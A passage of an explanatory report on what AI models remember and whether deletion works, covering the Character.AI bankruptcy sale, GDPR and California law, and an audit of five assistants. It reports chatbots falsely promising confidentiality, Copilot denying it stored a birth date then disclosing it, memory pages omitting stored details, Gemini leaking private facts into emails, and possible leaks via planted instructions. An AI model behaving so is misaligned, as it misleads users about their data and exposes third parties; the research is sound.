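When a company goes bankrupt, its user records become assets that can help pay its debts. Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and set out to sell its business. It had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the service, according to a government filing described in Smalley (2026), *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*.

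Under American bankruptcy law, if a bankrupt company's privacy policy forbids it to pass personal data to outsiders, any sale of that data must either be consistent with the policy or win the court's approval after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman has had a chance to advise. Much therefore depends on what the policy promised. The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Department of Justice, called Character.AI's policy "ambiguous" because it suggested that the company could sell at least some chat histories. Yet the policy also said "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

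The chatbots had given much simpler assurances. When asked whether conversations were private, one replied that it would share nothing without the user's explicit permission. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts that a character posing as a therapist made a similar promise to testers from two consumer groups: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." A lonely teenager could hardly have been expected to know that a language model produces such sentences because they suit the role, and that it has no power over the company's assets.

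At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman, and the US Trustee chose Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026). The ombudsman advises the court but can't veto a sale.

On 14 November Character.AI picked a $10 million opening bid from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been incorporated the day before. Character.AI wanted to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge would approve the bid only if the backer was disclosed. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

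The signed contract gave users little protection. According to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, it required a court order that would transfer the chats without further consent and free the buyer from liability for earlier conversations. Character.AI's promises to the buyer about user consent and age checks expired when the sale closed. The buyer accepted no privacy or safety rules for the period after the sale, and the contract ruled out a court order imposing duties the buyer had not agreed to.

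Forty-two attorneys general, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, filed an objection on 23 November to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile, internet address and any risk score. Some chats concerned self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The attorneys general complained that the buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell everything. They argued that privacy law still applies in bankruptcy, including the federal rule that companies need a parent's verified permission to share the data of children under 13.

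They asked the court to reject the terms and the opening bidder, and to keep children's chats and other sensitive data out of any sale. Their filing opposes the sale of chats that users wrote "when they were minors" (quoted in Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). That would also cover chats written by people who are now adults.

At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the platform, including its AI models, with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney won a separate licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Character.ai denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters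 and chat histories, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data would transfer.

The company's defence is partly convincing, because many users would be upset to lose years of conversations and a buyer can't run the service for them without the records. But the need to keep the service running doesn't justify letting the buyer use the chats for other purposes. The company says the buyer is committed to maintaining its privacy standards, but users can rely on that only if the final contract or the court's order makes it binding.

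The exclusion of minors is the clearest gain from the objection, but it has limits. If the company goes by users' current age, the buyer may receive chats that a 19-year-old wrote about an eating disorder at 16. The company may also fail to detect children who gave a false birth date. If a parent asked a character for advice about a daughter's self-harm, those chats can be transferred even though they describe a child, because the account belongs to an adult.

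The AI models are also part of the sale. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built the models, since they may derive from data the company had no right to collect or use. If the company trained them on minors' conversations, excluding the minors' accounts from the sale would not remove what the models had learned.

The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the sale around the end of the month. Users who want their chats kept out of the sale have a better chance if they request deletion before it closes, while Character.AI is still bound by its own policy. After that, under the terms the states opposed, they would have only whatever deletion rights their state's privacy law gives them against the new owner.

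## What data protection law requires of an assistant that remembers

In the European Union, users have legal rights against the company that holds their data, whatever choices its settings page offers. The parts of the GDPR that matter most for assistant memory are the right of access (Article 15), the right to erasure (Article 17), and the duty of data minimisation (Article 5(1)(c)), which applies even if nobody complains.

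### What a user can ask to see

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a company must tell anyone who asks whether it processes data about them. If it does, it must supply a copy and explain why it uses the data, who has received it, how long the company expects to keep it and, if someone else supplied it, where it came from. The first copy is free. People need not give a reason for asking, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in a 2023 case about a dental patient's records. The company has one month to reply and can take up to two more months if the request is complex.

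In 2017 the same court held that an examiner's written comments on an exam script are personal data about the candidate. By that logic, the right covers the entry about the ulcer and any guess about the user's income, whether or not the product's memory summary shows them.

In October 2026, Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, reminded users that providers of AI assistants keep more than memories. According to its ten-point public guide, *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, they also keep data for security, abuse detection and technical logging, as well as user profiles and scores. The guide tells users to request access if they want to know what these records contain.

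The cousin has the same right but would find it hard to use. The company has only a mention of a cousin in someone else's chat, with no account to match it to, and Article 11 doesn't oblige a company to collect more information just to identify someone. The cousin could supply details that help to locate the chat, but would first have to suspect that it exists. Even then, the company must not harm the user's rights by handing over a private conversation, so it might at most disclose the one sentence.

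### When a user can demand deletion

A company doesn't have to delete data simply because someone asks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, sets out six grounds for erasure in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

- the company no longer needs the data for the purpose for which it collected them;
- the person withdraws consent, and the company has no other legal basis;
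- the person objects successfully, or objects to direct marketing;
- the company processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires the company to delete the data;
- the company collected the data from a child through an online service, on the basis of consent.

For a user who wants an assistant to forget an ulcer, withdrawing consent is the most useful ground for erasure. Article 9 of the GDPR bans the processing of health data except under listed conditions, and for a consumer assistant the obvious condition is the user's explicit consent. If the company never obtained valid consent, the user can argue that it held the data unlawfully. The ground covering data collected from children still applies after the user grows up, so a European who confided in a chatbot at 15 could use it at 19.

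The user has less control when the company relies on its legitimate interest in running a better product, a legal basis that requires it to weigh its interests against the user's. The user then has to object, and the company can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that outweigh the user's interests.

The first ground may fail even after the wedding, because the company can reply that it keeps the information about the ulcer to personalise future answers, and the information may never stop being useful for that purpose. This ground is weaker when a company words its purpose loosely.

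Article 17 also has five exceptions. Those for public health, for archiving and research, and for freedom of expression will seldom apply to private chats. The other two cover legal obligations and legal claims. The difference matters in the New York Times case because the exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member state law, so an American judge's order to preserve chats would not qualify by itself. A company in OpenAI's position would have to argue that it needed the chats for "the establishment, exercise or defence of legal claims", which is plausible for chats that reproduce newspaper articles but much harder to argue for every deleted conversation about someone's health.

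A company that lawfully refuses to delete data still can't use it freely. The EDPB expects the company to restrict its use of the data or keep it in a separate system, and criticises organisations that do neither. The company should therefore not use a chat it keeps for a lawsuit to build the user's profile.

### Collecting and keeping less

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* in February 2026 for organisations that deploy AI agents. It illustrates the data minimisation duty with an organisation that wants to know whether one employee is on an event's guest list. The organisation's agent could download the list and search it, which would mean processing every guest's data, or it could ask the organiser about that one person. The AEPD adds that a human assistant would face the same choice, and that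 the result depends on how the organisation designs the task.

The agency also applies the duty to each step of a task. When an agent answers email, it needs the recipient's name to send the message but not to check the grammar, and it doesn't need to analyse the text when sending. On this approach, an assistant that needs the date of the wedding should look it up in the calendar rather than search the whole mailbox, where it may also find the cousin's news.

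Memory also raises the question of what data to keep after a task ends. The AEPD asks whether a customer service agent really needs past customers' personal data to handle later complaints. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, concludes from the guidance that keeping data "just in case" can conflict with minimisation.

A company chooses the purpose against which others judge whether its use of data is necessary. According to Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised concerns in a January 2026 report on AI agents that organisations may set their purposes too broadly or give agents unlimited access to data. If the purpose is to be a helpful assistant, data minimisation has little effect unless an authority rejects that purpose as too vague.

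### California's deletion right and the DROP platform

California's privacy statute lets users ask any business it covers to delete personal information collected from them, without needing one of the GDPR's six grounds. The business has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it gives notice. The law allows many exceptions, including security, fixing faults, legal obligations and internal uses that fit what the customer would reasonably expect. An assistant company might claim the last of these for memory, though that would be hard to justify when the user has just asked it to forget.

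Californians can ask to see the inferences a company has made about them, but they may not be able to have them deleted. The state's deletion right covers personal information "collected from" the consumer, and a guess about someone's income is something the company produced. European users have a stronger position because the GDPR's erasure right extends to any personal data about them, whatever its source.

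California's Delete Act of 2023 created DROP, a platform through which a resident can tell every registered data broker at once to delete their data. It opened to the public in January 2026, and since August brokers have had to check it at least every 45 days. A data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about people with whom it has no direct relationship. An assistant company has a direct relationship with its users, so a DROP request would not delete what the assistant remembers about them, such as a user's ulcer. To have that deleted, the user has to write to the company or use its settings.

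The company has no such relationship with the cousin. It could fall within the definition if it sold information about people its users mention, but reading a cousin's email to answer a user's question is not a sale.

### How European regulators treat memory

The AEPD describes two extremes for organising an agent's memory. An organisation can put everything about every user and task into one store and let the agent decide what to use, or it can divide memory by purpose, case and user. The agency advises organisations to consider dividing it, partly so that a password supplied for one task doesn't turn up in another. In a personal assistant, divided memory would prevent a note made while choosing a restaurant from influencing help with a job application. A single running summary of the user, such as ChatGPT's, is closer to the undivided store.

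The AEPD also recommends expiry dates for stored entries and, in some cases, a way for users to turn persistent memory off. It distinguishes turning memory off from telling the model to ignore what it has stored, so ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" doesn't count by that standard.

Logs are a harder case because they both protect and expose people. An organisation needs a record of what its agent did to investigate mistakes, and may need one to answer an access request. But a language model that serves many tasks can accumulate the prompts from all of them in its log. The AEPD's solution is to have the model's log record only the source and type of each request, while the organisation keeps whatever fuller record each task needs separately.

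When several agents share the work, the user may not know where copies of their data have gone. CIANum, France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs, published a note on this problem with the CNIL, the French data protection authority, in July 2026. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* describes systems in which a central agent directs specialised ones, each with its own memory. A user who deletes a sensitive file from a folder shared with such a system can't easily check that every agent has deleted the contents. The copies can also become inconsistent, so that one agent has a record that the user's ulcer has healed while another still orders mild food. And someone who wants to exercise a data protection right may not know which agent collected the information, where it went or which company to ask.

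All three authorities agree that the GDPR's rights apply to memory and that agents make those rights harder to use. The AEPD recommends designing the system for access, correction and erasure from the start. CIANum also suggests separating agents' memories and giving users an emergency stop button. Neither the AEPD nor CIANum accepts that an agent's autonomy excuses the company behind it.

These documents have limited legal weight. The AEPD's February guidance does not cover domestic use, so it applies only by analogy to someone planning a wedding at home. The French note is not binding, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, and the ICO said its report is not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The documents still indicate how these authorities would probably interpret the GDPR, which is binding in the EU, if they received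 a complaint about an assistant's memory.

In its October advice for people at home, by contrast, the AEPD recommends that users delete memories through the settings and not rely on asking the assistant to forget. If the assistant used a booking site, they must contact that site separately, because deleting the assistant's records has no effect there. They should also look for services that list the data they hold, including inferences, and give priority to assistants that process data on the user's device. The advice is sound, but few users will follow all of it for every service they use.

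### What organisations do with erasure requests

The EDPB's review examined how erasure works in ordinary organisations. In 2025, 32 authorities questioned organisations about their procedures, and 764 replied. Nine authorities opened formal investigations or continued existing ones, while the other 23 only gathered facts. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as average.

The sample provides little evidence about AI companies. More than half the replies, 431, came from public bodies such as town councils. The authorities had contacted 7,943 organisations, and four authorities that sent very large numbers of questionnaires had response rates between 0.6% and 14%. The EDPB suspects that some organisations stayed silent because they had no procedure or feared an investigation, so the real situation may be worse than the replies suggest.

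Some organisations made basic mistakes about the right to erasure. Several thought that letting people close their account satisfied an erasure request, even though the data stayed in their internal systems. One believed the right did not cover personal data in emails.

Half the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing data from backups and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one, and many excluded backups from erasure by default without explaining why. The EDPB accepts that editing a backup is not always wise, because an organisation may need an intact copy after an attack, but it says the organisation should then keep track of erasure requests and apply them again whenever it restores its systems. Otherwise a user could delete the entry about the ulcer and find it back after a server failure.

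The GDPR does not yet settle how long a deleted item may remain in a backup. Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay", and the EDPB says only that it may issue guidance on what this means for backups. California's regulations are more definite, allowing a business to leave the data in a backup until it restores that backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose.

Many organisations anonymise data instead of deleting them, often because they want to keep statistics. The law allows this if nobody can still identify the person, but several authorities found organisations that had only replaced names with codes or masked part of a record. This mistake is especially easy to make with chat data because the remaining text can still reveal who wrote it, as with the New York Times logs.

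### The Digital Omnibus

The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its negotiating position on 21 October 2026.

The Council kept the existing protection on one point by rejecting the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Under the Commission's definition, information would not necessarily have counted as personal even if it could be used to identify someone. A company that stored chats under codes instead of names might then have argued that the chats were no longer personal data in its hands, and that nobody could demand access to them.

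The dispute now concerns a new article on AI. The Vienna privacy group noyb, led by the lawyer Max Schrems, attacked it in *AI* (2026), two days after the vote. On its reading, the law would presume that a company has an overriding legitimate interest whenever it processes personal data "in the context of AI". That would cover old chats and social media posts, including those of people who have never been customers of an AI company. Schrems calls this "digital expropriation". The Council's text refers to the right to object, but noyb replies that this right would apply anyway, so the reference adds no protection.

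The Council argues that simpler rules reduce costs and help European companies compete. Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council's presidency, said the changes would do this "while maintaining established policy goals". White describes the article more mildly than noyb does, as clarifying the legal ground for AI training while requiring appropriate safeguards. noyb also doubts the economic argument, because most European companies lack the data and capital to match American ones.

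The governments had opposed such an article in April, when a draft explicitly rejected it, as Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Their reversal within six months suggests that the question is still politically open. The campaign group EDRi had also objected to such a rule in an earlier draft, warning in *The Digital Omnibus* that it could create a presumption in favour of reusing data on a large scale.

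If noyb is right about the text, the main practical effect for users of assistant memory would be that deletion becomes harder. A user who has given consent can withdraw it without explanation, but one whose data is processed under a presumed legitimate interest has to object and may have to argue for the objection. The cousin would be in the same position. Health data would keep their separate protection under Article 9, although the Council also wants to allow some use of sensitive data for AI training, with safeguards.

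None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had not agreed its position when the Council did, and negotiations between the institutions can't start until it has.

### Do deletion duties push providers to hold less?

Some advocates of user-held data argue that laws like these already favour their approach. A company that stores a profile must be able to find every copy, answer requests within a month, pass deletions on to others who received the data, and deal with its backups. It must also protect the profile from theft and may have to produce it in court. A company that answers a prompt and then discards it avoids most of this, because it has nothing to hand over or erase if the user later asks.

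Data protection law still applies to an assistant that discards each prompt after answering, because reading a prompt and computing an answer is already processing. The company needs a legal basis, and also a condition under Article 9 of the GDPR if the prompt contains health data, such as a mention of an ulcer. It must tell users what it does with their data, keep the data secure, and have proper contracts with any firm that runs its servers. Data minimisation applies to whatever the product fetches from a mailbox to build the prompt. The company must also actually discard the prompt, including from its logs, because users can ask to see their data in abuse-monitoring records even if those are kept for only thirty days.

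Deletion duties make storage more expensive, but probably not by enough to change what companies do. Most of the organisations in the EDPB's review had received no erasure requests in two years, and about 70% received fewer than ten a year. The provider of a popular assistant will receive far more, but software can handle most of them, and the provider will weigh the cost against the commercial value of an assistant that knows its user. The GDPR was already in force when OpenAI introduced dreaming and when Anthropic lengthened its retention of chats used for training.

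A company can also meet these duties without storing less. They encourage it to be able to find everything about a person quickly, which is possible even with a large store if it is well indexed. The AEPD advises organisations to catalogue what their agents remember so that they can search and delete it. Organisations must also be able to prove that they comply, which gives them a reason to keep logs, and the EDPB lists automatic records of each deletion among its good practices.

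Companies offer to store no data for some business customers, who have lawyers and can take their contracts elsewhere. This suggests that bargaining power has done more than erasure law to reduce storage. Data minimisation would be a stronger legal tool than erasure because it applies to every user whether or not they ask, but only if authorities are willing to rule that a particular memory feature keeps too much.

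### Who is responsible when the user holds the store

Moving the record to the user's own device changes who is legally responsible for it. The GDPR does not apply to a person who processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so nobody needs a legal basis to keep an address book or a diary. This household exemption also covers a note on the user's phone about the ulcer and the pregnancy.

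The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In 2003, under the directive that preceded the GDPR, it ruled against a Swedish church volunteer who had written about colleagues on a public web page and mentioned that one had injured her foot. The court found that publishing to a page anyone could open was not a private activity, and it treated the injury as health data. In 2014 it held that the exemption did not cover a home security camera because the camera filmed the public street. A user who lets an assistant publish the wedding guests' dietary needs on an open website could therefore lose the exemption, as could a professional wedding planner who keeps the same notes for clients.

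The exemption protects only the user. The GDPR still covers companies that provide the means for household activities, so a provider has duties even when its customers are private individuals. Its exact role is less certain when the user keeps the memory and sends only a prompt. The provider might be the user's processor, since it acts on the user's instructions. But it also decides how long to keep logs, how to look for abuse and whether to train on the text, and for those decisions it is a controller. The AEPD makes a similar distinction for business use. It says an outside service that handles personal data for an organisation is normally a processor, but that using the data for the service's own purposes, such as retraining a model, raises separate questions of responsibility.

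| Arrangement | Who is responsible for the record | What the user can demand | What the cousin can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps the memory | The provider, as controller | Access, correction and erasure from the provider | The same, if the provider can find the data |
| An employer supplies the assistant | The employer, as controller, with the provider as its processor | The same rights, from the employer | The same rights, from the employer |
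| The user keeps the memory and a provider's model answers prompts | The user, under the household exemption; the provider answers for the prompts | Lawful handling of prompts, and access to or erasure of any logs | The same from the provider, nothing from the user |
| Memory and model both run on the user's device | The user, under the household exemption | Nothing from the software's maker, unless the software sends data back | Nothing under the GDPR |

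The last arrangement makes most of these rights unnecessary for the user. Someone who holds the only copy of their data can read and delete it without sending anyone a request, provided the software allows it.

If the note stays at home, fewer strangers can read about the pregnancy, and no company can train on it or lose it in a bankruptcy. But the cousin also loses the legal rights they would have against a company. The AEPD reminds users that authorising an assistant to read their mail doesn't entitle them to do as they like with other people's information, and asks them to think about who else is in a data source before connecting it. If the user ignores that advice and keeps the note at home, the cousin can't complain to a data protection authority and has to ask the user to delete it.

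## What users can see and what survives deletion

If, a month after the wedding, the user wants the assistant to forget the ulcer, they can press a delete button or send a legal request. Either way, the company's software has to remove the remark from the chat history, a summary, possibly a search index and several backups. Each needs a different operation. The user sees only whether an entry has gone from the screen and whether the assistant still mentions the ulcer.

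### From hidden to gone

A deleted chat disappears from the user's view before the company erases it. OpenAI removes a deleted conversation from the user's account view immediately and schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same timetable for Claude chats. Google aims to hide deleted data immediately and stop using it for personalisation, but generally takes about two months to clear it from its storage systems.

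A May 2024 Google document for cloud customers describes the stages of deletion, with periods that match those for ordinary accounts. The system marks the data for deletion, usually within a day, and may then deliberately keep it recoverable for up to 30 days in case somebody deleted it by mistake. After that, the software has to reclaim the space. A large database stores many records together in big files, and removing one record means rewriting the rest of its file, so the database skips marked records and rewrites its files only at intervals. Two months is normally long enough for two rounds of rewriting.

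Hiding a deleted chat that mentions an ulcer stops anyone who opens the account from reading about it. But until the provider destroys the stored copy, a thief with access to the storage could still take it, or a court order like the one in the New York Times case could require the provider to keep it.

| Provider | After the user deletes a chat | What the company may keep for longer |
|---|---|---|
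| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Hidden at once, destroyed within 30 days | Chats it has already separated from the account, and data it needs for security or legal reasons |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Hidden at once, destroyed within 30 days | Chats flagged for breaking its rules, up to 2 years; safety scores for those chats, up to 7 years; feedback, 5 years; training copies without identifying details, up to 5 years |
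| Google (Gemini) | Hidden at once, destroyed after about two months | Encrypted backups, up to 6 months; chats that human reviewers have read, up to 3 years |

The exceptions in the last column can matter more than the standard periods. For example, if Anthropic's software flags a chat by mistake, the company can keep the resulting score five years longer than the chat.

### Entries, summaries and embeddings

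Saved memories can outlast the chats they came from, and companies have changed the rules. In Claude's older design, Anthropic updated the memory summary within 24 hours of a deletion, so deleting the restaurant chat would also have removed anything the summary had taken from it. The topic files that replaced the summary give users a list they can read and edit, but the files stay until the user deletes them separately. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude’s memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) dates the change to 25 August.

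Users of Microsoft's Copilot can easily misjudge which data is deleted. According to Microsoft's general Q&A page, Copilot forgets its memories when the user turns personalisation off. But on the privacy page for the app released on 18 August 2026, Microsoft says turning memory off does not delete memories already saved. In the business version, an administrator can have chats deleted after three months, but Microsoft says this leaves users' memories in place.

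A summary is harder to correct than a list because it has no separate entry to remove. Suppose it reads "Organises family meals and prefers mild food because of an ulcer". Software can cut the last four words, but the preference for mild food still hints at the reason. The dependable method is to discard the summary and write a new one from the remaining chats. That works only if none of them mentions the ulcer, and the assistant may well have repeated it in later answers. OpenAI's "Sources" panel can help users find chats that mention it by showing which chat, saved memory, file or email contributed to a personalised answer, though OpenAI warns that the panel may not show everything.

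Embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of a chat, can be difficult to delete immediately. To search millions of them quickly, software commonly links each embedding to its nearest neighbours and follows the links. Removing one outright would break the paths that run through it, so many systems flag it, leave it out of the results and remove it when they next rebuild the index. The company also needs a record of which embeddings came from which chat, because the software may have split one long conversation into ten pieces, each with its own embedding. The retention pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give no separate period for embeddings, so users can only assume that the general deadlines apply.

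### Backups and encryption keys

A backup is a snapshot of a whole system, including many users' records. To remove a single chat, companies usually stop copying it into new snapshots and wait for the old ones to expire. Google makes daily, weekly and monthly snapshots and allows six months for the last one containing deleted data to expire. If the user deletes the chat about the ulcer on 1 June, a copy could remain in a backup until the end of November. For files that business customers store in ChatGPT, OpenAI's backups may keep a copy for up to 30 more days.

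Encryption can avoid the wait. If the company encrypts each piece of data with a separate key, it can destroy the key and leave the encrypted data where they are. Six monthly snapshots may still contain the chat, but nobody can read it. Google uses this technique, called cryptographic erasure, in one of its cloud storage products.

Deleting data by destroying its encryption key works only if the key covers no other data, since a company can't destroy a key that also protects other people's chats without losing those chats too. The company must also destroy every copy of the key, including any in its backups. Even then, destroying a chat's key doesn't affect a memory entry stored under a different key or a readable copy in a log. Google wrote its description of this method for cloud customers, so it isn't evidence that Gemini chats receive the same treatment.

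### Removing a remark from a trained model

None of these operations affects a model that has already learned from the chat. Anthropic tells users that after they delete a chat or turn off training, their data will still be part of training runs in progress and of finished models. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers and other identifying details before training. That reduces the harm if a model repeats part of a chat, but the rest of the chat stays in the training data.

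The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says in draft guidance that erasure "may not be possible without retraining the model" or deleting it (quoted in *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026).

Retraining means building the model again without the data, so the new model can't contain any trace of the remark. But training a large model takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, and deletion requests arrive every day. In practice, a company can leave deleted chats out of the data for its next model and withdraw the old model when the new one is ready, but the remark survives for as long as the old model does.

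Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation in *Machine Unlearning* (2021). They split the training data into separate parts, train a small model on each part and combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. With twenty parts, removing one remark means retraining one small model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. The saving disappears when many people request deletion at once, because a hundred requests spread at random over twenty parts have about a 90% chance of reaching every part. Each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which makes the method a poor fit for large language models, whose abilities depend on training one model on as much text as possible.

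Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead. One common approach looks for weights that make this quantity small:

L(data to keep) − λ × L(data to forget)

Here L measures how badly the model predicts a text, and λ sets how strongly the procedure pushes towards forgetting. The procedure trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and everything else well. If λ is too small, the remark survives, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at unrelated tasks.

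Experiments published in 2025 suggest that these unlearning methods often hide information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. Rounding the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model smaller and cheaper to run, raised that figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding largely erased the changes.

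Shengyuan Hu and colleagues took a model that had been treated to remove the text of the Harry Potter novels and briefly trained it on general encyclopedia text about the books. The model again produced passages from the novels word for word. In 2026, Jarin and colleagues still described reliable removal as an open challenge.

Both recoveries require access to the model's weights, which ChatGPT's users don't have but the provider does. A thief would also have access, as would a company that bought the model, which the buyer of Character.AI is about to do. A provider might also accidentally undo its own unlearning when it compresses a model to save money.

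The model's weights are probably the smallest part of the problem for the remark about the ulcer, because a single remark seldom leaves a recognisable trace in them, whereas a memory entry is stored so that the assistant can repeat it.

### How the FORGETMENOT audit worked

Jarin and colleagues tested whether assistants repeat such details after users delete them. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 conversations with free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Replika, an AI companion app.

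The researchers invented two users and gave each 83 attributes, including a blood type, a credit score, pets, a layoff and drug use. They chose rare but plausible values, such as an uncommon chronic illness in a young adult, so that an assistant would be unlikely to guess them.

In one version of the conversations, the invented users mentioned these attributes while asking for help with emails, budgets or health questions, without asking the assistant to remember anything. In the other, they pasted in a text that contained the attributes and phrases such as "remember this", then asked the assistant to summarise or rewrite it.

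The researchers checked what each product's memory page displayed, asked each assistant what it remembered in general, and then asked for every attribute by name. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task that required the attribute or an urgent request to finish a sentence containing it. They ran these tests with everything intact, after deleting the chats but keeping the memory, and 48 hours after deleting both. They repeated each configuration three times.

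OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checked whether each answer contained the right value. Its grades matched human labels on 99% of 500 sample answers, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the results.

### What the memory pages left out

After ordinary conversations with ChatGPT had been deleted, its memory page showed 33 of the 83 attributes. When the researchers asked generally what it remembered, ChatGPT listed 26. When they asked about each attribute by name, it gave the right value at least once for 59. Together, the three methods showed that it had stored 67.

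The page showed 40% of the 83 attributes, specific questions recovered 71%, and all the measures together found 81%, or 67 attributes. Specific questions missed eight attributes that the page or the general answers revealed, so even 67 may be too low.

Jarin and colleagues report that memory pages revealed "around 20%" less on average than specific questions did. That average gap is 21 percentage points, but products differ too much for it to describe any of them well. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

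| Assistant | On the memory page | Recovered by specific questions | Stored by any measure | Stored but not on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 67 | 34 (41 points) |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 33 | 33 (40 points) |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 28 | 28 (34 points) |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 49 | 17 (20 points) |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 26 | 5 (6 points) |

Claude did best, though five stored attributes were missing from its page. The page and the questions each produced 21 attributes, so Jarin and colleagues report a gap of zero, but the two sets were not the same. Gemini's zero is less surprising, because Google began adding its summary page only in November.

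OpenAI can reply that it has always said the summary may omit details, and Replika tells users that some memories sit in a "deeper system" outside the Memory tab. Microsoft is in a weaker position because it says that Copilot does not remember "demographic or other sensitive data", but the researchers recovered such data from it. In one test, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth, then disclosed it when prompted indirectly. Users therefore can't rely on either an assistant's memory page or its denials to learn what it has stored.

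Pasted text made most assistants store more. Copilot's total rose from 40% of the attributes to 65%, Claude's from 31% to 47% and Gemini's from 34% to 45%. ChatGPT already stored most of them, and its total rose by 4 points. Replika's fell by about 12 points. A user could trigger this by accident, for example by pasting the cousin's email into an assistant to draft a reply. If the email says "please remember that I can't eat raw fish while I'm pregnant", the assistant may treat those words as an instruction from the user. The audit used only details about the account holder, so it doesn't show how often assistants would save the cousin's news.

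### What the assistants still revealed after deletion

After the researchers deleted both the chats and the memories, every assistant still revealed some attributes. The table shows how often the assistants gave the right value when asked for an attribute by name, and the average over all the tests after deletion, including those with indirect prompts.

| Assistant | Chats deleted, memory kept (ordinary conversations) | Both deleted (ordinary conversations) | Both deleted (pasted text) | Average of all tests after deletion |
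|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

ChatGPT has the worst figures. Deleting its saved memories after the chats were gone reduced its share of correct answers by only 8 percentage points. It could still report details such as ulcerative colitis, the approval of an American work visa, estrangement from parents and drug use. Replika still revealed mental health problems and self-harm.

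Copilot's results are the strangest because deletion made almost no difference after ordinary conversations, but the same procedure reduced correct answers from 33.3% to 1.9% after the pasted text. A permanent flaw in Copilot's deletion should have affected both results. More likely, one deletion failed or took longer than the other, though the published figures don't show which of these happened.

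### Personal details in Gemini's emails

Jarin and colleagues also tested whether an assistant with access to email would send remembered details to other people. They could test only Gemini, because the other four assistants did not send emails on their own during the experiments. They counted a detail as leaked if it appeared in the email that arrived but nowhere in the current conversation, since it could then only have come from memory.

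Gemini leaked the attribute in question in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. The emails disclosed a home address, a mother's maiden name, a student visa and emergency surgery after a miscarriage. Identifiers such as passport and credit card numbers leaked less often, at 10%, which suggests that the safeguards detect numbers more reliably than private events.

The test conditions favoured leaking. The memories came from the pasted texts, the researchers had deleted nothing, and they wrote prompts to draw out the details. The 31.9% is therefore evidence that such leaks can happen, but it does not measure how often they happen to ordinary users. Someone who plants instructions in a web page or email that Gemini reads might cause similar leaks, but the audit did not test a full attack of that kind.

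Deletion settings don't help once such an email has been sent. Google notes that deleting a sent message from an account doesn't remove recipients' copies. If an email Gemini sent to the caterer mentioned the ulcer, the user would have to ask the caterer to delete it.

### How far the audit can be trusted

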